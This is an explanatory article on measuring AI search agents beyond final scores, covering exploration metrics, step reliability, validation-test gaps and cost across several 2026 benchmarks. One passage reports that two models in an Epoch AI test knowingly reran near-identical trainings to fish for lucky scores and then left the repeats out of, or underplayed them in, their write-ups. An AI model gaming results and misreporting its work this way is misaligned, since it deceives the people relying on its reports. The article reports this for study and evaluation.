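# Process measures for AI search agents: exploration, reliability, efficiency and cost

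## What a search agent does and what its final score leaves out

A search agent is an AI system that looks for an answer or a better solution through a series of trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It is usually built around a large language model, a system trained on text that can write prose and code. Other software carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model.

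There are two main kinds of search agent. A solution-search agent edits a program, runs it, reads the measured result and edits again. AI research agents, which try to improve machine-learning methods, work this way. An information-search agent sends queries to a search engine and reads documents until it can answer a question.

Developers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark usually reports a final score, a single number for the agent's end result, such as the accuracy of the program it built or the share of questions it got right. To capture what this score misses, some researchers now also compute process measures from the full record of a search. These measures cover how widely the agent looked, how often its attempts worked, how soon it made progress and how much it spent.

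### Improving a program over 100 trials

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives research agents 18 machine-learning tasks. One addresses the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new. A network learns to recognise handwritten digits a few classes at a time, without storing old examples to practise on, and must recognise all of them at the end. The agent starts with a baseline program that uses an established method and reaches an average accuracy of 0.271, and it has to raise that accuracy.

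The agent receives a description of the task, the code, the baseline's results and a list of the files it may change. It proposes an idea, and an editor turns the idea into code. The changed program then trains and produces a new accuracy figure, which the agent reads before proposing its next idea. Zou and colleagues count each run of the program as one step, even if it fails to produce a figure. The agent's budget is a limit of 100 steps, and the model can deliberate for any length of time between steps without using up the budget. Other experimenters set budgets in hours or computing time. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent tried in the run, with the results.

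During the search, the agent sees scores from validation data. When someone tries 100 variants and keeps the best one, part of its lead is luck, because some variants happen to suit the particular examples used for scoring. Zou and colleagues therefore keep back a separate set of test data. After the last step, their software computes the final score by testing the program with the best validation result once on this data.

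On the digit task, the best of three runs by an agent named Autoresearch ended with an accuracy of about 0.91, which was 0.641 above the baseline.

### Answering a question through dozens of queries

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 hard questions. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. In one question, the agent has to name the state bird of a state identified only by clues: the fifth-tallest capital building, population growth of 2.1%, the year the governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho.

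The agent running on the model Kimi K2.6 tested the clues against candidate states and capitals, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and arrived at Idaho after 37 searches. The agent running on GLM 5.1 read the border clue as allowing places outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and answered "Himalayan monal" after 38 searches.

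Each step is one round, in which the agent reasons and then searches, opens a document or gives its answer. Some models send several queries in one round, so GLM 5.1 made its 38 searches in 20 search rounds, while Kimi K2.6 used 37 search rounds. Liu and Zhu capped every run at 128 rounds and 150 minutes. The agent has nothing like validation data to check its guesses against during a run, so it has to judge for itself when it knows enough to stop.

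### Harness and strategy

The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and a loop to act in. The strategy is the agent's rule for choosing what to try next. Published agents usually bundle the two, so when one agent beats another, the reason may be a better strategy or just a better code editor. To separate the two, Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same editor, the same system for running experiments and the same language model, GPT-5.4, but let each agent keep its own strategy.

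Most strategies for solution search belong to one of three families. One is greedy search, in which the agent keeps a single current best program. It tries a change to that program, keeps the change if the validation result improves, and otherwise undoes it. Autoresearch works this way. Greedy search progresses quickly while small changes improve the result, but tends to stall once they no longer do.

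A tree-search agent keeps earlier attempts, including ones that are not the current best, as branching points it can return to and develop in a new direction. Agents differ in how they choose a branch. The AI Scientist v2 picks the one with the best result so far, while AIRA also gives weight to branches it has seldom visited.

In evolutionary search, the agent keeps a population of programs, picks parents from it, has the language model write altered versions of them, and lets these compete for places in the population. OpenEvolve runs several populations in parallel and reserves places for programs of different lengths and degrees of novelty, so an unusual program can survive without being the best.

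Despite these large differences, Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 had nearly the same average score over the 18 tasks.

### What the score drops

A reader can learn very little about a run on the digit task from its final score of 0.91. The score doesn't show when the agent made its progress. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can reach the same score by finding a good direction early or after long trial and error. Averaged over all 18 tasks, Autoresearch first beat the baseline at step 9 and found its best program at step 91, but it had made about four fifths of its validation gain by the halfway mark, which matters to anyone paying for the computing time. The score also leaves out failed attempts. About 18 of Autoresearch's 100 steps gave no usable result because the program crashed, ran too long or broke a rule of the task.

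A score can also rise substantially while the agent explores little beyond its starting point. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes two models that improved the training speed of an image classifier by about 23%. Most of the gain came from shortening a training schedule that was longer than necessary, from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75. Both models considered using smaller images early in training, the idea the model Fable used to beat the best known result, but neither tried it. Someone who saw only the 23% could easily have guessed that the models had found a new idea.

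The final score also doesn't show whether a second run would give a similar result. Autoresearch's 0.91 was the best of three attempts at the digit task. The reported mean implies that the other two gained only about 0.24 on average, which puts their average accuracy near 0.51. The AI Scientist v2 was even more erratic on this task, with a best gain of 0.727 and a mean of 0.349. Three runs are too few to establish either agent's typical result, but they are enough to show that one run doesn't reliably predict the next.

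The final score also leaves out cost. Li and colleagues ran seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, three times each, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Based on the best of the three runs for each task, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.790 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.772. Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $90 a task in model usage, and GPT-5.5 cost about $16.50.

### Choosing, repairing and forecasting

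The importance of these omissions depends on how the score will be used. For choosing an agent, repeatability and cost probably matter most. Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.237 between the strongest and weakest model when they averaged the three runs, but only 0.122 when they took the best of the three. A laboratory that can afford several attempts and has a reliable way to pick the best result may do well with a cheap, erratic model, but the average is more useful to someone who will run the agent once.

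A final score alone can lead to the wrong fix. Some information-search agents answer incorrectly even after finding the decisive document, and more searching does not help them. Liu and Zhu note that a wrong answer nonetheless looks like a failure to find the evidence, so the obvious remedy is more searching or a better search tool. In the bird question, GLM 5.1 made one more search than the agent that answered correctly, but it had misread a clue and needed some way to notice that.

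It is harder to forecast from a final score how an agent would do with more time, because the score doesn't show whether the agent has levelled off or is still finding improvements, though the trajectory of scores during the run might. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment with 153 unattended runs, agents tried to train a small language model to a set quality in as few training iterations as possible, starting from a program that needed 3,290. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had got down to 3,100 and Kimi K3, working in Prime Intellect's own harness, to 3,125. After roughly three and a half days, Kimi K3 was at 2,930 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at 3,058, so anyone who had used the one-day scores to choose a system for a longer run would have chosen the wrong one. Prime Intellect generally launched several runs per model and continued the promising ones, so this compares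 two selected runs, and chance may account for the reversal.

### Research agents in late 2026

Research agents now do well at improving a program when a clear number measures success. In the Prime Intellect experiment, the best agent, running on Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 iterations. This closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record of 2,600, though the agent's ingredients all resemble published ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

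*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can invent a new method. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time on specialised AI chips to devise a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had been exposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models with prior knowledge of the published technique still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

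Their account also shows why people read trajectories. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. According to the transcripts, each model knew that the repetition would make its result look better than it was. Fable 5 wrote that the point of its extra runs was "to fish for better checkpoints". When the models wrote up their work, GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeated runs out altogether and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention.

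### The case for the final score

A stricter final score would probably have caught the inflation too. Prime Intellect accepts a record only after the agent's program has trained eight times from random starting points that the agent cannot alter, and only if the average beats the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. A result that passes this test is hard to dispute, because anyone can rerun the finished program to check it.

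The final score also measures what users want. A company that needs a faster training program gains nothing from an agent that explored widely but didn't find one. Unlike the final score, process measures depend on a theory of how a good search should look. For example, to compute how far an agent travelled from its starting program, somebody has to define the distance between two programs. Process measures can also make a good agent look bad. The AI Scientist v2 wasted about 27% of its steps, more than any of the other five agents that Zou and colleagues compared, yet it had the highest average score.

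Final scores need tasks on which success is easy to check, and the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that such evaluations cover only narrow work. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it gives little reason to prefer process measures, since any measure of how early an agent made progress needs a trustworthy score at every step. A process measure therefore has to prove useful, for instance by predicting how an unfinished run will turn out or by helping to identify a fix that then works.

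## Measures of exploration: spread, reach, distinct solutions and direction

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two programs. Counting changed lines would overstate the effect of renaming a variable that occurs often, and understate the effect of a new training method that fits in three lines. Zou and colleagues instead use a neural network to turn each version of the code into a point in a high-dimensional space. A run of 100 steps produces a cloud of points, and four formulas describe the cloud's shape and its position relative to the starting program.

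### From a codebase to a point

The network, GraphCodeBERT, was trained to fill in missing pieces of code and to predict data flow, meaning which variables pass their values to which others. It converts a piece of code into an embedding, a list of numbers that can serve as coordinates. Because of the data-flow training, snippets that differ only in their variable names should be close together in these coordinates, and snippets with similar wording but different data flow should be far apart.

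Zou and colleagues join the files that the agent may edit, split the text into chunks of fixed length, use GraphCodeBERT to turn each chunk into one summary vector, and add these vectors together. The sum is the position of the codebase at that step. Only valid steps, meaning those that gave a usable result, are included, so a failed attempt adds no point to the cloud even if it tried something very different.

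### The formulas

Let $e_t$ be the position of the program at valid step $t$, $n$ the number of valid steps, $\bar e$ the average position across all attempts, and $e_{\text{base}}$ the position of the starting program.

Spread is the mean distance of the attempts from their own average position:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert e_t-\bar e\rVert$$

In the first version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues called this same quantity "exploration diversity".

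Reach is the greatest distance between the starting program and any attempt:

$$\text{reach} = \max_{t}\lVert e_t-e_{\text{base}}\rVert$$

Uniqueness is meant to capture how many distinct families of solution the agent tried:

$$\text{uniqueness} = \frac{\text{number of clusters}}{n}$$

The clustering procedure starts with each attempt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that are closest on average. It stops when no two groups are closer than 0.015. The distance is cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

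Effective dimension describes direction. A cloud of points can be long and thin, like a cigar, or extend equally in many directions, like a ball. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the points along the $i$-th of the cloud's principal axes (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix), then

$$\text{effective dimension} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Physicists and statisticians know this expression as the participation ratio. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along one axis, and $k$ when it is spread equally along $k$ axes. For example, a value of 1.45 would arise if 81% of the variance lay along one axis and 19% along a second.

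### A worked example

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the formulas work. The starting program sits at (0,0). Agent A tries (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0), moving along a line. Agent B tries (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), one step from the start in each direction.

Agent A's average position is (2.5,0), and its attempts lie 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away from it, which gives a spread of 1.0. Agent B's average position is the starting point, and every attempt lies 1 away, so its spread is also 1.0. Spread therefore doesn't show whether an agent moved steadily away from its starting point or stayed around it. Reach and effective dimension do distinguish the two agents, since A has a reach of 4 and an effective dimension of 1, while B has a reach of 1 and an effective dimension of 2.

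If agent B makes one more attempt, at (10,0), its reach jumps to 10. The squared deviations from the new average position add up to 82 along the horizontal axis and 2 along the vertical axis, so the effective dimension is 84² / (82² + 2²), or about 1.05. Judged by reach and effective dimension alone, agent B's search now looks more far-reaching than agent A's and almost as focused, even though it is scattered apart from one distant attempt.

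A run longer than five attempts dilutes the effect, but not equally for all the measures. If agent B repeats its four small moves 25 times before making the one excursion, spread returns almost to its old value, but reach is still 10 and effective dimension is well below 2.

| Search | Spread | Reach | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent B | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B, plus one attempt at (10,0) | 3.3 | 10 | 1.05 |
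| Agent B's moves 25 times over, plus one attempt at (10,0) | 1.1 | 10 | 1.6 |

### What the six agents scored

The averages over all 18 FML-bench tasks differ a good deal between agents. The agents include The AI Scientist v1, which generates a batch of ideas at the start and works through each one separately, and AIDE, a tree-search agent that switches between improving its best program and repairing broken ones.

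| Agent | Spread | Reach | Uniqueness | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 28.4 | 139.6 | 0.047 | 1.45 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 23.7 | 122.6 | 0.063 | 1.78 |
| Autoresearch | 23.4 | 110.6 | 0.034 | 1.71 |
| AIDE | 16.2 | 73.0 | 0.036 | 2.97 |
| AIRA | 14.6 | 71.2 | 0.041 | 2.75 |
| OpenEvolve | 10.9 | 42.4 | 0.080 | 3.72 |

Zou and colleagues call the pattern of The AI Scientist v2 and Autoresearch "far-and-focused". OpenEvolve shows the opposite pattern, with the highest uniqueness and the lowest reach. By these measures, it kept many kinds of program but stayed close to the baseline. The variety fits its design, which reserves places for unusual programs.

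Reach and effective dimension rank the agents in almost exactly opposite orders. A single excursion can both raise reach and lower effective dimension, as it did in the worked example, so the two measures may often reflect the same event. They may not be separate evidence that some agents go far and that the same agents keep to one direction. Plotting each attempt's distance from the baseline would show whether a run moved away steadily or jumped once.

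### Does distance track a change of method?

All four measures assume that programs with different methods lie further apart in the embedding space than programs with the same method. Zou and colleagues have not repeated the analysis with a second embedding model. They argue indirectly that the embeddings are unlikely to be noise, because the measures relate differently to the agents' results. This is weak evidence, since different formulas applied to the same embeddings can easily behave differently. The embeddings could also reflect something systematic but uninteresting, such as the amount of code.

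The assumption also looks doubtful for some edits. In the image-classifier speedrun described earlier, most of the gain came from shortening the training schedule, which can be as small an edit as changing one number. Such an edit should barely move the embedding, while adding a long block of logging code moves it more without changing how the program learns. For research on new methods, it is reasonable not to count changing a number as exploration. Even so, embedding distance measures how much GraphCodeBERT's embeddings of the code differ, not how differently the programs behave or how original the idea was.

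Some hand-labelled data allows a rough check of the reach measure. A PhD student labelled five randomly chosen steps from every run, 1,620 in all, by the kind of change the agent had proposed. The AI Scientist v2 stood out for changes to the network architecture, and it also has the greatest reach, as one would hope. But Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v1 came closest to only tuning the training recipe, and their reach is well above that of AIRA and OpenEvolve, which made more changes to data handling.

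Autoresearch can end up far from the baseline because its search is greedy and many small accepted edits add up. A greedy agent moves away from its starting program because it keeps finding improvements, so its reach is partly a result of its success. Anyone who wants to use reach to explain success has to separate the two.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could collect program pairs that experts judge to use the same method but different wording, along with pairs judged to use different methods but similar wording, and check whether the distances distinguish the two sets. Repeating the test with two or three embedding models would show how much the result depends on GraphCodeBERT.

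### Longer code and longer runs

Because the chunk vectors are added up, longer code may raise reach by itself, a problem that Zou and colleagues do not discuss. If an agent's edits make the code one chunk longer, the sum gains a whole extra vector, whatever that chunk does. Inserting a few lines near the top of a file also shifts the later chunk boundaries, which can change the vectors for code the agent never touched.

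Growth of this kind could also lower effective dimension. If the summary vectors of different chunks point in broadly similar directions, a program that keeps getting longer moves out along roughly one line, as agent A does, and its run looks far-reaching and focused. It is unclear how much of the "far-and-focused" pattern comes from growing files. The formulas do not correct for length, but averaging the chunk vectors instead of adding them would remove most of the effect, and plotting reach against file length would show how large it is.

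For the same reason, raw reach is hard to compare between tasks, because some tasks give the agent much more code to edit than others. When Zou and colleagues built an agent that monitors its own reach, they adjusted for this by dividing its reach by the greatest reach that any run had achieved on that task. The averages in the table above use raw reach, so tasks with long files may weigh more heavily.

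Reach also depends on the number of attempts, because a maximum can rise but never fall as a run goes on. If the distances of attempts from the baseline followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the agent's habits never changed, the expected maximum would be about 2.9 after 10 attempts and 5.2 after 100. All the FML-bench runs had the same limit of 100 steps, which removes most of this difference, although an agent with more failed steps still has fewer chances to raise its maximum. Reach should not be compared between benchmarks with different budgets. The distance that 90% of attempts stay within would be a steadier measure, since one unusual program could not determine it.

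### How different is distinct?

The uniqueness threshold of 0.015 corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees between two vectors. Multiplying average uniqueness by the average number of valid steps gives a rough estimate of the number of clusters per run. Autoresearch produced about three clusters in some 82 valid steps, and OpenEvolve six or seven in about as many. On the nine tasks where improvements were rarest, AIDE produced fewer than two clusters in about 90 valid steps. At this threshold, most of a run falls into one or two clusters, so the measure distinguishes few of its solutions from one another. A stricter threshold would give more clusters and might change the agents' ranking.

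Because uniqueness is the number of clusters divided by the number of valid steps, an agent can raise its score by failing more often. Three clusters give a uniqueness of 0.033 over 90 valid steps, but 0.06 over 50. Growing files should distort uniqueness less than they distort reach, because cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors.

Such a choice can also determine whether separate runs appear to have ended up in different places. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that repeatedly wrote and revised optimisation algorithms, which look for the lowest or highest value of a mathematical function. The study described each algorithm by five numbers about how it behaved when run, such as how often it found an improvement and how long it went without one. It then divided this space of behaviours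 into cells and treated all algorithms in the same cell as one. When the cells were 0.01 wide, separate runs hardly ever shared one, but when the same algorithms were grouped into cells 0.1 wide, the runs of most versions of the system joined into one large network.

Describing programs by their behaviour also avoids the doubt about logging code, since two programs that do the same thing get the same numbers. However, someone has to choose which behaviours to record and be able to observe them while the program runs.

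### Coverage of a space with known limits

Each algorithm in that study had 10,000 tries at finding the best point of a function inside a five-dimensional box, where every coordinate is a real number between −5 and 5. Van Stein and colleagues recorded every point that each algorithm tested, so they could examine how well the points covered the box.

One of their measures is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball that is centred in the box and contains none of the agent's points. Smaller values mean better coverage. If agents A and B from the worked example were searching a square from −10 to 10 on both axes, A would have a dispersion of 14.9 and B of 13.5, so B would cover the square slightly better despite its much smaller reach. B's excursion to (10,0) would leave its dispersion at 13.5, because the emptiest regions are the two corners on the other side. Dispersion is therefore much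 harder than reach to improve with a single lucky or careless jump.

Two further measures use the distances between tested points. The first is the mean distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the run. The second, the exploration percentage, is calculated on batches of points from the run. It is the average distance between the points in a batch, as a percentage of the average distance expected for random points. In the five-dimensional box, random points are about 9.1 apart on average, so a batch whose points average 4.6 apart scores about 50%.

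These measures need a search space with known limits and numerical coordinates, and a record of every point tried. In program search, nobody can say where the space of possible training methods ends, so an empty region of embedding space may contain no sensible programs. Covering a space also gets harder very quickly as dimensions are added. In five dimensions, 10,000 points amount to a grid of only about six per axis, and a research agent has 100 attempts in a space with far more dimensions.

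Wide coverage doesn't always mean better search. In this study, the better algorithms tended to have low nearest-neighbour distances and fairly low exploration percentages, because they spent much of their time refining good points.

### Checkpoints in a simulated world

When there is a complete list of things to find, exploration can be measured without distances. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in three text-based simulated worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents had no task except to explore for up to 100 steps. The paper's score, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the share of listed checkpoints that an agent found.

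The list comes from the internal state of the program that runs the world. It contains places the agent can visit, objects it can handle and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. The scoring software compares fixed strings with the text the agent receives, so it doesn't need a language model as a judge. A place counts when its description appears, an object when the agent sees it after interacting with or examining something, and an action when the agent succeeds at it.

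In one simulated bedroom, an agent that opened the drawers, picked up a book and a mug, and discovered that it could carry only one thing at a time covered 87% of the checkpoints in 49 steps. Another agent looked around once, stopped and covered none. The measure also distinguishes discovery from activity. In the science world, Llama 3.1 8B covered 34% of the checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89%, although both used nearly all of their 100 steps. Averaged over the three worlds, Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3% and the small open model Qwen3-4B 28.5%. In the household, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 97%, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

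An agent gets credit for a checkpoint when the object appears on the screen, even if it never uses the information. To test whether the explorers had learned anything useful, Ye and colleagues gave each one's written summary to the same model, Qwen3-4B, which then carried out tasks in the same worlds. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on average with notes from Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 2.2 points with notes from its own exploration, apparently because thin or repetitive notes distracted it.

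This measure is limited by its need for an answer key. Someone has to extract every place, object and working action from the environment and decide which are relevant enough to list. This is possible in a simulated kitchen but not for an open research problem, where a complete list of the worthwhile ideas would require having already done the research.

### Exploration weighted by reward

An agent can also explore a great deal to no purpose. *Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a measure of exploration that depends on how well the task turned out. One of its test environments is a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

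The calculation starts with two counts, the products that appeared in the agent's search results and the products whose pages it opened. It divides each count by the average for a fixed pool of runs by other agents and keeps only the surplus. An agent that saw twice as many products as the average has a surplus of 1, and an agent at or below the average has a surplus of 0. If $X$ is the sum of the two surpluses, the amount of exploration is

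$$P = 1-e^{-X}$$

This lies between 0 and 1 and levels off, so endless browsing brings little extra credit. The task reward $R$ also lies between 0 and 1. Effective exploration is $R \times P$, wasted exploration is $(1-R)\times P$, and the difference between them is the efficiency score:

$$\text{efficiency} = P\,(2R-1)$$

Suppose an agent sees twice as many products as average and opens one and a half times as many pages. Then $X$ is 1.5 and $P$ is about 0.78. The agent's efficiency is +0.78 if it buys the right product, but −0.78 if it buys something worthless after the same search. The measure therefore can't be used to distinguish a bad search from a good search followed by a bad choice. Guan and colleagues acknowledge half of this problem, noting that successful runs get inflated scores whether or not the exploration contributed to the success.

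When the reward is below one half, the efficiency formula counts any extra exploration as a loss, even if that exploration raised the reward. In their own results on 44 hard shopping tasks, the agent they trained to explore earned an average reward of 0.45 but had an efficiency of −0.12, while an earlier agent that hardly explored earned 0.23 and had an efficiency of 0.00. They called a task hard if the earlier agent had scored below 0.5 on it, which tilts the reward comparison in the exploring agent's favor.

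This approach needs a task reward, a pool of other runs to define what is normal, and hand-written rules for what counts as an item in each environment. The scores depend on which runs are in the pool. Because the reward arrives at the end of a run, the measure only works on finished runs.

### Saying "explore" and exploring

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare an agent's stated purpose with its choices. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose experiments from seven existing datasets in chemistry, biology and materials science. In one dataset, each experiment combines a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature, with 1,728 possible combinations. In each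 of ten rounds, the model picked a small batch of experiments and received the measured results.

Every experiment is a combination of labelled parts, so the distance between two experiments is easy to define. Novelty is the share of parts in which a new experiment differs from the most similar earlier one. A reaction that changes only the solvent, one of its five parts, has a novelty of one fifth. Rarity is higher when the chosen parts have rarely been used before. Coverage gain is the share of all available parts that a batch tries for the first time.

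All of these measures tend to change during a campaign, because finding anything new gets harder. Akke and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a random choice among the remaining experiments would get. A result of zero means the model explored as much as random choice would. This corrects for the effect of run length on reach, but it requires a finite list of options to draw from at random, and there is no such list of all possible edits to a program.

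Another language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the stated intentions from the reasoning. Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning traces, and when a model proposed exploring specific options, the next batch included at least one of them 94% of the time. But for models working without extra tools, the strength of the stated intention had almost no correlation with novelty or rarity, and only a weak one with coverage gain. The models stayed closer to experiments they had already seen than almost all of the statistical methods tested alongside them did.

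These results are compatible. A model can write that it will explore an untested solvent, choose that solvent, and copy the other four parts from the best reaction so far. The new experiment then matches the written plan but is still close to an earlier one. This would also explain why coverage gain, which counts the new solvent, does slightly better than novelty.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. In a check on one dataset, GPT-5-mini's ratings of intention agreed fairly well with those of two other models (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.71), but had a correlation of only 0.24 with the number of exploratory ideas that a separate procedure found in the same reasoning. Noisy ratings weaken any correlation, but they are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the same rating method found a positive correlation with all three measures once the models had a statistical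 tool that estimated how uncertain each untested experiment was.

The correlation was even stronger when the models kept the tool but were no longer shown the list of past experiments. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models stay too close to the examples they are shown. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not change any of the exploration measures.

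## Measures of step reliability and of how early gains arrive

The exploration measures in FML-bench exclude every step that gave no usable result. Other measures count those failed steps, compare the agent's validation result with its test result, and record when the agent made its gains during the run.

### Success, completion and valid steps

In the first version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues measured reliability with two ratios. The step completion rate is the share of its allotted steps that an agent carried out. The step success rate is the share of those carried-out steps that gave a valid result.

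Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 steps, stops after 7, and gets valid results from 6 of them. It looks reliable by its success rate, which is 6/7, or 0.86, but its completion rate is only 7/100, or 0.07.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, behaved much like this. Running on Claude Opus 4.1, it averaged a success rate of 0.83 and a completion rate of 0.07 over eight tasks. On one task it took a single step, which worked, so its success rate for that task was 1.00. That one step counts as much in the average as the 16 steps it took on another task. Over all eight tasks, about 42 of its 55 steps worked, a success rate of 0.76.

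The later version of FML-bench replaces both ratios with the valid step ratio, the number of valid steps divided by the number allotted. It equals the product of the older two:

$$\frac{\text{valid}}{\text{carried out}}\times\frac{\text{carried out}}{\text{allotted}}=\frac{\text{valid}}{\text{allotted}}$$

The invented agent scores 0.06, and Claude Code, with 42 valid steps out of a possible 800, scores about 0.05. The new ratio is harder to misread than a success rate, but it gives the same score to an agent that stops after six valid steps out of a possible 100 and an agent that takes all 100 steps and fails 94 of them, though the two need different fixes. Early stopping also had more than one cause in the first FML-bench. Claude Code often stopped because the model ended the run, while AIDE ran through a commercial cloud service that sometimes broke down, and those breakdowns are not evidence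 about the quality of AIDE's search.

An agent that stops early can still do well, though not always. On a task where colour is a misleading clue to a digit's identity, Claude Code took three steps and matched the best accuracy of any agent, 0.504. On the task about forgetting earlier digits, it stopped after two steps with an accuracy of 0.234, below the baseline.

### Why a step fails

A step can fail because the program crashes or times out, because the agent breaks a rule, or because the program finishes but produces an unusable number, such as an undefined value. The rules depend on the task. In one FML-bench task, for example, the agent has to make it harder for an attacker to work out which images a classifier was trained on, while keeping the classifier's accuracy within one percentage point of the baseline. Tampering with protected files also breaks the rules, and the software undoes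 the change.

The PhD student who classified a sample of the edits in the later FML-bench also labelled every failed step by type, roughly 6,300 of 32,400 steps. Zou and colleagues found that some agents mostly ran out of time, while others were prone to invalid results. The valid step ratio alone would not show which problem an agent has, and the fixes differ. An agent that runs out of time needs smaller experiments or a longer time limit, while one that produces invalid results needs to check its output before submitting.

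Benchmarks also differ in which failures they count against the agent. Li and colleagues exclude failures caused by the computing environment, which seems fairer to the agent but requires someone to decide what caused each failure. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do quantitative research, reports the share of hypotheses that fail engineering checks and counts how often an agent resubmits the same code unchanged. The resubmission count is useful because an agent that repeats a failed attempt has learned nothing from the error.

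Counting every failed step as waste is a strong assumption, because an agent can use an error message to work out what to fix. Ambitious changes may also fail more often than cautious ones, which may partly explain why The AI Scientist v2, with its many architecture changes, had a valid step ratio of 0.73, against 0.89 for AIDE. But Zou and colleagues found that the type of edit alone did not predict reliability. The ratio also varied with the task. On the nine tasks where improvements were rarest, it fell to 0.68 for The AI Scientist v2 and rose to 0.88 for OpenEvolve.

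A step can also be valid without improving the program. In the first FML-bench, AIDE sometimes wrote new components that the program never called. Such a program runs without error and reproduces the baseline's result, so the step counts as a success.

### The gap between validation and test results

To put different tasks on one scale, Zou and colleagues divide each improvement over the baseline by the difference between the best and worst possible values of the task's metric. For accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the gain is the increase in accuracy. A result below the baseline counts as a gain of zero.

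The signed validation-test gap is the validation gain minus the test gain for the program with the best validation result. A positive gap means that the program gained more on the validation data used during the search than on fresh test data. By Zou and colleagues' formula, a negative gap means that the program gained more on the test data, although they write that it indicates harder test data.

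Their comparison of agents uses the absolute gap between validation and test gains, ignoring which is larger. The average gap runs from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2 to 0.045 for OpenEvolve, which is not small next to average test gains of 0.13 to 0.19. However, the average absolute gap is above zero even when validation scores are right on average, because chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Counting losses as zero can also make the gap look too small. If a program gains 0.05 in validation and loses 0.10 on the test data, the recorded gap is 0.05, but the actual gap is 0.15.

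When an agent keeps the best of many results, some gap between that result's validation score and its accuracy on fresh data is almost inevitable. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and measures each on 1,000 validation examples. Each score then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points due to chance. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best program should score around 83.2% on validation but about 80% on fresh data.

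In the first version of FML-bench, this luck also affected the final score, because the benchmark reported the best test result from any step. An agent that used all 100 steps had more chances of a lucky result than one that stopped after seven. The later version prevents this by testing only once, at the end.

In a real search the inflation is usually smaller than in the example, partly because the programs really do differ in quality. In a model of the problem by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, if luck has a standard deviation of $e$ and true quality a standard deviation of $s$, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its quality by

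$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and about 2.5 for 100. If the true accuracies of the 100 programs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the inflation would drop from 3.2 points to 1.2.

Using the same validation data for every program also reduces how much the winner's score is overstated. An unusually easy set of examples raises all the scores together, so it gives no program an advantage. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared sharing examples with drawing separate ones for each candidate. For the same total number of examples, sharing reduced the overstatement by a median factor of 4.9. Part of that reduction comes from scoring each candidate on more examples.

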